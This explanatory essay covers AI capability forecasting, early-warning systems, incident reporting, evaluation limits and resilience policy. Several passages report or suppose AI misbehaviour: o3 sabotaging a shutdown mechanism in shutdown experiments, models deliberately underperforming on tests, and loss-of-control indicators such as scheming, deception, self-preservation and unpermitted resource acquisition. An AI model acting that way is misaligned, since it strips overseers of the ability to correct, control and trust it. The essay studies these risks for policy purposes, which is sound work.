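The six depend on one another, so it would be a mistake to count how many apply to a field. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, faster and more numerous copies just produce more answers. If people already do nearly as well as anyone could, extra practice will give the machine very little advantage over them. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is true of many of the fields people worry about.

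### Irreducible error and the predictions of April 2025

In "AI as Normal Technology," an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that what matters about AI is power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and that people have always gained power by using tools. They think few real-world tasks are like chess, where human limits let machines pull far ahead. They expect many other tasks to have high irreducible error, meaning error that no amount of skill can remove because the outcome is partly random. If trained people are already close to that minimum error, AI can do only slightly better.

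Forecasting shows how this works. Suppose an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster reports *q*. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and lower is better. Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If the true probability is 0.7 and the forecaster says 0.6, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster would still score 0.21.

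On this basis, Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, least of all when those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They expected the same result for persuading people to do things that go against their own interests.

They admit that the predictions need sharpening. It is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration (being 90 percent sure of things that happen 80 percent of the time) or running out of patience with someone who won't be persuaded. "Meaningfully" also needs a number. In the example above, perfect knowledge improves the score by less than 5 percent, but a gain too small to notice in a forecasting tournament could be worth a great deal to a trader or an army. Suppose the price in a betting market implies the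 same probability as the forecaster's estimate, so that a contract paying a dollar if the event happens costs 60 cents. Someone who knows that the true probability is 70 percent makes an average of 10 cents per contract, a return of 17 percent.

The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that Sotala describes, provides some evidence of where the floor on forecasting error lies. It used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, on which random guessing scores 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, called "superforecasters", scored 0.25, while the others scored 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. Unless the questions had become much easier, a good part of the error left after the first year was reducible. But a score of 0.07 leaves little room for improvement, so the first prediction looks well founded for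 questions like those in the contest, which were mostly about events less than a year away.

Forecasters' accuracy falls toward chance for events three to five years away, and nobody knows how much of this is due to randomness and how much to ignorance. Ignorance is easy to mistake for randomness. Weather forecasters relied mostly on guesswork until they learned from meteorological theory which signs to look for, and much of what had seemed random turned out to be predictable. The lowest error a forecaster can achieve depends on the information they can get and use, so an AI system that can use more information may achieve a lower error.

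The argument fits persuasion less well. People who refuse to hand over their savings usually do so because they want to keep the money, and this resistance limits a persuader more than chance does. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that tests of AI persuasion often leave out this resistance. In one study they discuss, some tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without being persuaded. We can learn little from such results about whether an AI system could talk someone into a dangerous act. We also can't conclude from them that human persuaders are near the limit.

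Steinhardt expected the opposite result. He argued that con artists become skilled by practicing on hundreds of people, and that a model talking to a million users at once gains 114 years of experience in an hour. How much it learns depends on feedback, which is immediate on whether a customer bought something but may never come on whether a conversation changed someone's vote.

### The criteria applied to five fields

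The table rates five fields on each criterion. The ratings are rough judgments, and "disputed" marks cells where Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Steinhardt or Sotala.

| | Finding software flaws | Mathematics | Geopolitical forecasting | Persuasion against self-interest | Laboratory biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automatic checking** | Strong | Strong | Slow | Partial | Weak |
| **Cheap practice** | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
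| **Value of speed** | High | High | Low | Low | Low |
| **Value of many copies** | High | High | Some | High | Low |
| **Value of wide reading** | High | High | High | Some | High |
| **Room above human level** | Large | Large | Disputed | Disputed | Probably large |
| **What to expect** | Superhuman early | Superhuman early | Small gains on near events | More attempts first, better ones perhaps later | Design and planning well before bench work |

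Finding software flaws does well on every criterion. Steinhardt pointed out that a model could probably reliably search a given target for a given type of flaw, and that it is easy to see whether an attack works. The model could also download open-source code and practice on it before targeting someone else's system.

Mathematics is an equally good example, since the work is all thinking and writing, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Steinhardt made a testable forecast about it. He gave even odds that the 2030 model would prove more of five random theorems from a combinatorics journal than the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, and do so faster. According to Philosophical Multicore's blog post *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), AI was answering century-old conjectures every week by August 2026.

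The criteria give mixed results for geopolitical forecasting. An AI system can read far more news than any analyst, but it has to wait months to learn whether a forecast was right. Using past events partly avoids this delay, provided the system hasn't already read how they turned out.

Persuasion is the field where the ability to run many copies matters most. A program no better than an ordinary swindler can still hold a million conversations at once. If one in a thousand succeeds, there will be a thousand victims, even though the program hasn't outperformed anyone by the standard of the 2025 prediction.

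Laboratory biology combines skills that AI is likely to master at different times. Steinhardt thought AI could plausibly become superhuman at protein engineering, because the program AlphaFold already was in that area. He also expected AI to master physical work later than digital work, since physical data cost more to collect and evolution has made people better at handling objects than at algebra. Cells also take time to grow, and running more copies of a model doesn't add lab space. By these criteria, AI will probably read the literature and design molecules very well before it can reliably carry out an experiment or work out why one failed. Anyone assessing AI-assisted biological weapons therefore has to ask which of these abilities an attacker lacks.

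### Objections

"Superhuman" has a clear meaning in chess, where players have ratings and games have winners, but persuasion has no such scale. A system might outdo every human fundraiser at collecting small donations and still be unable to persuade anyone to join a monastery. A claim that a system is superhuman at persuasion should therefore specify the task, the stakes and the people the system is compared with.

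Whether AI outdoes humans in a field depends heavily on which humans it is compared with. Kapoor and Narayanan deny that AI is more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people who have AI to help them. By that standard even a chess program isn't superhuman, because its owner can copy its moves. Someone worried about misuse often needs a much lower standard, because an assistant as good as an average con artist makes an unskilled criminal more dangerous. A list of superhuman fields would leave out this danger, which is a limitation of the method.

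A field may also be too broad a category for these predictions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI systems combine superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within one field. An image classifier can label a huge range of pictures correctly and then mislabel one because of changes that no human eye can detect. They conclude that excellent performance at one type of task does not justify assuming broad ability. By the same reasoning, a ridiculous mistake does not show that a system is weak at everything else. It is therefore safer to name "finding flaws in source code" than "cybersecurity", which also includes tricking employees and staying undetected inside a network for months.

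A different worry is that the list only extends AI's present strengths. Philosophical Multicore observes that in 2021 AI could not do arithmetic reliably and could write only short snippets of code. Many of its most impressive abilities in 2026 were in areas where it had been almost useless five years earlier. A forecast that extended AI's 2021 strengths would have missed the most important developments. On this view, the trend implies that AI will soon learn to do things it now does badly. The post suggests that robot electricians might outdo the best human ones by 2029.

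This counts against the part of Steinhardt's test that asks where AI is already strong or likely to be, but much less against the other criteria, which describe the field itself. Mathematical proofs were just as easy to check in 2021, when AI was bad at arithmetic, as they are now. Sotala named mathematics and software security in 2017, before any language model could write working code, so he can't have based his choice on what the models could already do. His success with two fields doesn't prove the method, especially since he also thought AI could become very good at predicting human behavior in much the same way, which is still disputed.

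The objection does limit what the list can show. Fields can also change, as weather forecasting did. In their conversation, Cotra and Narayanan agree that present expectations would be upset if systems trained on games, code and other simulated tasks began to do well at messy real ones. Narayanan said such a result would count strongly against his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can advance. AI could then quickly overtake humans even in a field that offers little easy practice of its own. So the criteria are better at picking out fields where AI will excel early than fields where it never will. A low score for laboratory biology is a reason to expect a delay, and somebody should check from time to time whether that reason still holds.

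The remaining objection is that a superhuman ability does not by itself cause harm. A program that finds a software flaw has injured no one, and the software's owner can use the same program to repair it. Narayanan argues that defenders can automate their searches too, and that the common claim that attackers have the advantage because they need to find only one hole ignores layered defenses. He also asks whether would-be biological attackers lack the purely intellectual help that a model provides. If they mainly lack materials, screening orders for those materials may do more good than restricting models. A superhuman ability is at most one step in a threat model, since somebody still has to want the harm, get hold of the system and complete the other steps.

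Kapoor and Narayanan add that new technologies spread slowly because organizations take years to change how they work. Cotra replies that this slows helpful uses more than harmful ones. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it relies on a new tool, but a criminal does not, and serious damage does not require widespread adoption. Her point applies most directly to software, where the same connection that lets a program test an attack also lets it carry one out. In biology, an attacker with an excellent design would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work.

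## The case for early warning

An official may not know whether AI will be able to coach an amateur through that laboratory work in 2027 or in 2035. The official could still prepare in time by noticing, a year ahead, that models had begun to manage the easier steps. Advocates of early warning think many of AI's dangers are like this. They argue that people can prepare for a harm without knowing when it will come, as long as someone notices the signs early enough.

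In *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, Tkeshelashvili (2026) argues that people can monitor AI behavior that they cannot yet explain. She works at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, and her main concern is loss of control, in which the operators of an AI system can no longer stop or correct it. In the institute's *Q&A*, she adds that people would lose control gradually. A model might first withhold information, then mislead people, then act against their wishes, while seeming normal most of the time. If she is right, there will be early steps to observe, but her claim is itself a prediction about how the harm would unfold.

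*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) starts from the weakness of forecasts. In surveys, experts give widely different dates for when AI will reach some level of ability, and their answers don't show why they disagree or what would change their minds. A policymaker can do little with a date that might be off by decades, but can assign someone to watch for a particular sign. Advocates propose watching for abilities that developers test for, incidents in the world, and research milestones that experts have chosen in advance.

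### Abilities that come before the dangerous ones

A precursor capability is a lesser ability that people expect AI systems to acquire before a dangerous one. For instance, a model that can correct mistakes in a routine laboratory procedure may be close to being able to help someone grow a pathogen. Developers test for such abilities and decide beforehand which results they will act on.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. For each path, it defines the minimum abilities a model would need, called Critical Capability Levels. Google's staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to these levels. They also set an alert threshold low enough that a model should not go from there to the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff and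 outside experts study how near the danger is, and the company draws up a response plan, which will usually include tighter security around the model's weights, training to refuse dangerous requests, and monitoring of users. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels to catch significant risks that may appear before a model reaches a critical level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could kill on a catastrophic scale. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of the few hundred specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons of this kind. Another threshold covers AI systems that people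 rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. Anthropic would consider the last threshold, for automated research, crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled, probably in part because of automation. The company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic published its first such policy in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance think tank GovAI, says that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR counts nine companies whose policies cover how often to test.

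### Incidents and near misses

Tests cover only what the testers thought of trying, but incidents show what AI systems do when people are using them for something else. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company but excludes those in which an attacker directed the agent, which are ordinary security problems.

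A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident but did not become one. Safety engineers value near misses because a collection of them can reveal recurring weaknesses, which a single accident cannot do. The guidance asks developers to preserve logs, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before restarting. It also sets up channels for reporting to the agencies, which can then look for patterns across companies.

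This works only if developers notice incidents and admit to them. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and who knew about it helps plaintiffs as much as safety engineers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends some legal protection for companies that report early, independent investigation of serious cases, and mandatory reporting of near misses, including those in testing and internal use.

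Freely downloadable models are harder to cover. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. When a model runs on a stranger's computer, its developer has no logs to preserve, so reports would have to come from the people whose machines the worm attacked.

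### Milestones chosen by experts

Cremer and Whittlestone named their method after the canaries that coal miners took underground to warn them of bad air. It begins with an event that people worry about. The organizers ask experts which obstacles still stand in the way of that event, and turn each obstacle into a milestone. They prefer questions that draw on daily experience, so they would ask machine-learning researchers about the limitations of their own methods rather than about the route to human-level AI. The experts then draw a causal graph, with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B if progress on A would allow progress on B. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones that have many outgoing arrows or are bottlenecks that later milestones cannot get around.

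One of their examples is voter manipulation. The organizers would interview people who run online political campaigns, and might learn that targets stop replying once they realize they are talking to a bot. Bots with better language skills would overcome this obstacle, so language experts would map the milestones on the way to a convincing bot. A regulator could then monitor research on the canaries, which might include sentiment analysis (detecting the mood of a text).

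The other illustration is AI that can do economically useful mental work as well as an average adult. Cremer and Whittlestone drew the graph themselves, using interviews in which 25 experts described what current methods lacked. They found three candidate canaries, including flexible memory and the ability to reason about things that cannot be observed directly. They present the graph as tentative. A larger problem is that "flexible memory" has no agreed test, so experts could argue for years about whether a model has it. Sentiment analysis is easier to measure but much further from the harm.

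Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that the method doesn't help people choose which event to worry about. It could also speed up the progress it is supposed to monitor, because a good list of the obstacles to a technology helps anyone trying to build it.

### A warning scale and a public body

Intelligence agencies have long combined different signs into a single judgment. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the preparations an enemy would have to make before an attack, such as moving troops, and then watched for them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts this practice to AI. It distinguishes an indicator, a behavior that would be worrying if it occurred, from an indication, documented evidence that it has occurred. Resistance to shutdown is an indicator, and the experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out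 of 100 are an indication of it.

The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal competently, and drifting from intended behavior. A scale converts observers' findings into a warning level.

| Level | What observers would find |
|---|---|
| **0** | No indications anywhere |
| **1** | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
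| **2** | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| **3** | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators together |
| **4** | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| **5** | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

The scale gives officials and engineers a common vocabulary, but people can read it differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (August 2026) put that summer's incidents at Level 2, although it found three indicators together in one incident, which by the table looks like at least Level 3. The February paper leaves it to later publications to set out the measures that should follow a warning. Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues concede that by Level 4 the systems may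 already be in use at scale, and that AI may act faster than people can respond.

Several officials have asked for a public body to do this work. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, made the most detailed proposal in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She wants a council of technical leaders from AI companies and senior security officials to meet every week and examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities. The members would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is, and what they should do now if it were true. One senior White House official would have to decide what happens next.

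Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, said in September that Australia has a formal early warning system for cyber threats but still lacks one for AI (Xinhua, *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats*, 2026). In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a voluntary international pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

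Easterly supports her proposal with a list of ignored warnings, from engineers' concerns about the space shuttle Challenger's seals to the intelligence reports before the attacks of September 11, 2001. These cases show that institutions can disregard good evidence, but they are weaker support for a warning system because the list leaves out false alarms. Anyone designing such a system needs to know how many false alarms to expect and whether the true warnings would come soon enough.

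### Enough time to act

Lead time is the time between the first detectable sign of a harm and the harm itself. A warning is useful only if

lead time > detection delay + response time

Detection delay lasts until somebody who can act knows about the sign, so it includes interpreting the evidence and passing it on. Hoefer therefore recommends recording separately when an incident occurred, when the developer detected it and when the developer told those affected. Response time lasts until the protection works.

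Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precursor capability appears nine months before the dangerous one. The developer tests every six months, takes one month to analyze the results, and needs four months to build safeguards. If the precursor appears just after a test, the process takes 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 months and the safeguards come too late. If it appears just before a test, the process takes five months. If the precursor is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, the safeguards are ready in time in two cases out of three.

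The table repeats the calculation for other invented schedules, and for a lead time of only four and a half months.

| Months between tests | Months to respond | Longest total | Lead time 9 months | Lead time 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 11 | In time in 2 cases of 3 | Always late |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | Always in time | Always late |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | Always in time | In time in 5 cases of 6 |
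| 1 | 1 | 3 | Always in time | Always in time |

More frequent testing solves the problem when the lead time is long. If the lead time is short and the developer still needs four months to respond, even constant testing would fail, and the only remedy is to prepare the response beforehand. Such preparation has had less attention. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, finds extensive work on preventing loss of control and very little on what to do once it has begun. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls for emergency protocols for a risk whose warning signs researchers have already identified.

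### False alarms

Imagine a test for some dangerous ability that detects it 80 percent of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when it is absent. Suppose also that the ability is present in 5 percent of the models tested. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the ability, and the test catches 40 of them. The other 950 do not have it, but the test raises an alarm for 95. So there are 135 alarms, of which 40 are true:

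P(danger | alarm) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

Most alarms from this fairly good test are false, because models without the ability are so much more common.

It may still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. Let *B* be the damage that a precaution would prevent if the danger is real, and *C* its cost. If we care only about the average result, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of danger times *B* exceeds *C*. After an alarm, the probability is about 30 percent, so *B* must be at least 3.4 times *C*. Without a test, it is 5 percent, and *B* must be at least 20 times *C*. Suppose delaying a release costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if the danger is real. The expected benefit of the delay is only $5 million without a test, but about $30 million after an alarm, which is enough to justify the cost.

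Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues say that even a 5 percent chance of the worst kind of loss of control should make it a national priority. A chance that small can justify this if the harm is large enough. But for a harm that large, many cheap precautions would be worth taking even without an alarm, so the test is more useful for deciding about expensive ones, such as halting a project.

An easy first response to an alarm is to test again. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it will confirm 32 of the 40 true alarms and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so 77 percent of the confirmed alarms will be true. But the developer will dismiss eight real dangers, and the second test will add to the detection delay. The mistakes may also not be independent, because two tests that rely on the same unrealistic exercise will tend to be wrong in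 the same cases.

All these results depend on the assumption that 5 percent of models have the dangerous ability. If only 1 percent had it, about 7 percent of the alarms would be true, and if 20 percent had it, two-thirds would be. A warning system makes forecasts more useful, but someone who uses an alarm to make a decision still needs a rough idea of how likely the danger was beforehand.

Cremer and Whittlestone would accept extra false alarms, because they think it better to spend a little too much on monitoring than to miss a major change. This is sensible when an alarm leads only to closer study, but riskier when each alarm leads to a public emergency, because people stop listening. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, warn that without an agreed definition of loss of control, officials may both "cry wolf" over minor events and miss serious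 early signs.

### When precursors give no warning

The 80 percent detection rate above was an assumption, and nobody knows the rate for real tests of AI. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. If a model fails to break into a computer during a test, for example, other testers with other tools might still get it to succeed.

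Their example is a set of exercises in exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded at 5 percent of them. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that surround a model, and it succeeded at 71 percent on the first attempt and at all of them when allowed several attempts. A developer that had set its warning threshold at 50 percent would have passed the model after the first test, even though the same model could exceed that threshold with better scaffolding.

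The importance of abilities that testers miss depends on the threat model. For misuse, testers only have to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. That is feasible against amateurs, but much harder against a government or once anyone can download the weights. An AI system acting against its developers' wishes might use abilities that no tester had found, and it might deliberately do badly on tests. Developers can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of the task, but they have no examples of attacks that no human has invented.

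Even a perfect test of the precursor could fail to warn of the danger. In one of the two cases that Barnett and Thiergart describe, the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is smaller than the developer assumed, so a model acquires both between one test and the next. In the other, a model acquires both at once, perhaps because a single improvement in training produces both. More frequent testing can help in the first case but not in the second, where there is no lead time.

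A developer can still prevent misuse by testing a finished model before release and keeping it in-house if the tests reveal a dangerous ability, provided that nobody steals it. Barnett and Thiergart think this protection is much weaker against a misaligned system, which could do serious damage while the company was training it or using it internally. They conclude that test results can mark the latest point at which a developer must act, and that waiting for those results is dangerous.

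### What developers reply

Google's framework addresses several of these points. The alert threshold is supposed to leave a safety buffer, and the company may test more often or move the threshold if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. Its testers also try to give models the scaffolding and computing power that outsiders are likely to add. This reduces the chance of another result like GPT-4 Turbo's 5 percent, but the testers can't include techniques that haven't been invented yet.

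In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's approach. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities will not jump sharply when computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this is true, precursors of a new ability should usually appear before the ability itself. They do not assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, since AI systems that do research might speed it up enormously.

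The lead-time condition, however, requires calendar time. Anthropic's 2023 policy mentioned a sixfold buffer in the scale of its models. Its current policy illustrates a doubling in the pace of progress with an example in which effective scale (computing power combined with better algorithms) goes from growing 9-fold in a year to growing 81-fold in a year. A sixfold buffer would last about ten months at the first rate and about five at the second. Even continuous progress could therefore leave a developer too little time to build safeguards.

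Measuring the buffer is difficult too. In 2024 Anthropic reported that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, because rushed testing is less thorough. Testing more often may therefore shorten the detection delay but make testers more likely to miss something.

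Another possible reply is to act before a test is positive. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Acting early deals with the lower-bound problem better than a larger buffer does, because the developer no longer treats a negative result as proof of safety, but it will also produce more false alarms.

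The promises attached to the thresholds have become looser. In 2024 Google DeepMind said that if a model reached an alert threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause further deployment or development, or take additional steps such as more precise tests. The 2026 framework requires a response plan, which may consist of moving the alert threshold if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Google adds that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a critical level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate. That is understandable, but it delays the response when safeguards are most needed.

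Anthropic no longer promises to follow its recommendations for the industry even if its competitors don't. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place commitments it won't follow. Even an early alarm may therefore lead only to a published report. Anthropic suggests that third parties govern all the leading developers, which would weaken the competitive reason to continue. Easterly's proposal is more modest. Her White House official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and take the gravest risks to the president, but she does not mention a power to stop a release.

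## The case for resilience to any shock

A warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and some harms may come without one. Torchbearer Community's *Robust to what?* recounts how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals and banks. A hospital whose staff could work from paper for a day would have got through this, and would get through an AI-assisted attack on its computers in much the same way, without its managers having to predict either event.

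Advocates of resilience want governments to prepare for AI in the same way. In September 2026 Britain's AI minister urged other countries to strengthen their defenses, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026).

### Four ways to govern a new technology

In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) sort the ways of governing a technology by whether they work before or after harm occurs, and by whether they allow the technology by default. This gives four approaches, and they include an example of something each one suits.

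| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
| **Before harm** | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic changes to a flu virus) |
| **After harm** | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a self-driving car accident) |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger from the available evidence and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It works fairly well for a new chemical, because laboratories can test it on cells and animals before anyone sells it. Precaution means restricting a technology until someone shows that it is safe. Marchant and Stevens complain that people who favor precaution usually ignore the benefits lost in the meantime. Liability means making whoever caused a harm pay for it, which requires proving who caused it. If breathing in carbon nanotubes damages someone's lungs, the illness may take decades to appear, and the victim may not know which of many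 manufacturers to sue.

Marchant and Stevens illustrate the two parts of resilience with a storm that hits an electricity network. A resilient power company limits how many homes lose power and quickly reconnects those that do. Marchant and Stevens thought AI was best governed through resilience because the danger of a superintelligence seemed to them too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They recommended watching for early signs of real risks and building in kill switches.

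Kapoor and Narayanan adopted this scheme in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly, because the risks are hard to establish before people start using a system. They also think that existing estimates of the probability of catastrophe have no sound basis. An example of the difficulty from elsewhere in their essay is a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs in testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

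Analysis in advance is still useful. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer can estimate what a particular attack would cost without knowing how likely it is, but somebody has to describe the attack first. Marchant and Stevens themselves want a mix of all four approaches. In its summary of their article, the ASU College of Law stresses that resilience should reduce how much depends on risk analysis and precaution without replacing them entirely.

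### What governments would do

Kapoor and Narayanan divide resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad social resilience** | Protecting the free press and fair labor markets | Whatever happens with AI |
| **Groundwork for later defenses** | Research on risks, transparency rules, technical expertise in government | Whatever happens with AI |
| **Direct protections** | Early warning systems, defenses against identified AI risks, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Whatever happens with AI |
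| **Wider access to AI** | Open model releases, AI for defenders, several competing regulators | If AI is a normal technology |

Early warning systems are in the third group, so someone who favors resilience has no reason to oppose them. The same group includes defenses against identified risks, which require someone to identify those risks first. Kapoor and Narayanan also use "resilience" more broadly than Marchant and Stevens, who reserve it for limiting harm that has already begun. Kapoor and Narayanan also include making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model.

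Three researchers take a similar view in a guide for policymakers, written with the support of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. According to Régis and her coauthors' OECD post, the guide recommends that governments stop relying solely on predictions of how likely and how severe a harm will be. It recommends that they also reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads and keep the ability to adapt as they learn more. A hospital could apply the first two by replacing obsolete machines and separating its networks, so that an intruder in the billing network cannot reach the operating room systems.

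Adapting is harder for governments, because major US regulations often take six to eight years to write and about as long to revise. Marchant and Stevens suggest building revision into the rules. In 1990 California required that 2 percent of the cars each large manufacturer sold be emission-free by 1998, and 10 percent by 2003. Its regulators promised to review the program every two years and eventually relaxed it when the targets proved too ambitious.

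### What happened with bug-finding tools

The main historical case for resilience comes from cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan present it in their May 2026 reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Programmers have long had tools that search software for flaws automatically. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a program on random or malformed input and records what makes it crash. A symbolic execution engine treats the input as an unknown and works out which values would send the program down each possible path. Such tools can find flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone, including a criminal, could download them. But defenders had the same tools, paid for most of their development and had better access to the systems under test. They used the tools to find and repair flaws, and software became safer.

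Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions were painful. Worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. For a while attackers had a large advantage, and government action might have reduced the harm. These examples are evidence that society can recover from a very bad period online, but they concern worms and attacks on websites more than bug-finding tools.

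The analogy is weaker for a language model that can also write working attacks. A fuzzer typically produces a crash. An attacker then has to work out whether the crash reveals a usable weakness and write code to exploit it, which takes uncommon skill. The software's owner can often repair the fault without doing either. A model that writes the attack therefore probably saves attackers more work than it saves defenders. It still helps defenders somewhat, because a working attack proves that a flaw is serious and helps engineers decide what to fix first.

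Attackers also gain from speed. Torchbearer Community cites a 2026 Verizon report on data breaches, which found that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from months to hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital installs each software fix 30 days after its release. If criminals need 60 days from the release to develop an attack, the fix is in place in time, but if they need only one day, the hospital is exposed for 29 days. AI can help write the fix sooner, but someone still has to check that it won't break the hospital's equipment.

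So the analogy fits a large software company, which can search its own code before release, much better than it fits an organization that runs other people's software and updates it slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan largely accept this. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk, and they want AI-assisted security testing for them all. They would also extend bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws) beyond technology companies' products.

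### The argument against nonproliferation

The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits how many actors can obtain a powerful AI capability. A government might control exports of chips, license developers or forbid them to publish their models' weights. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even with all these measures, nuclear nonproliferation was only partly enforceable, and only because a bomb needs enriched uranium.

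They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are widely known, training costs keep falling, and downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict downloadable models, then access to closed models, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. Advanced chips are arguably a bottleneck, since few factories can make them, but controlling them does nothing about a trained model that people have already copied.

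Nonproliferation can also fail all at once. If a society's main defense is keeping a capability to a few people, a single theft of model weights or a much cheaper way of training will remove that defense everywhere. Concentration is also dangerous because a flaw in one model exposes every product that relies on it. Worms spread widely in the 2000s partly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Kapoor and Narayanan add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the access that safety research needs.

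Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about liberty, so they demand more justification for a measure that acts on anticipated harm or bypasses the normal legislative process. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. In the same period, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, before encryption became the basis of online banking.

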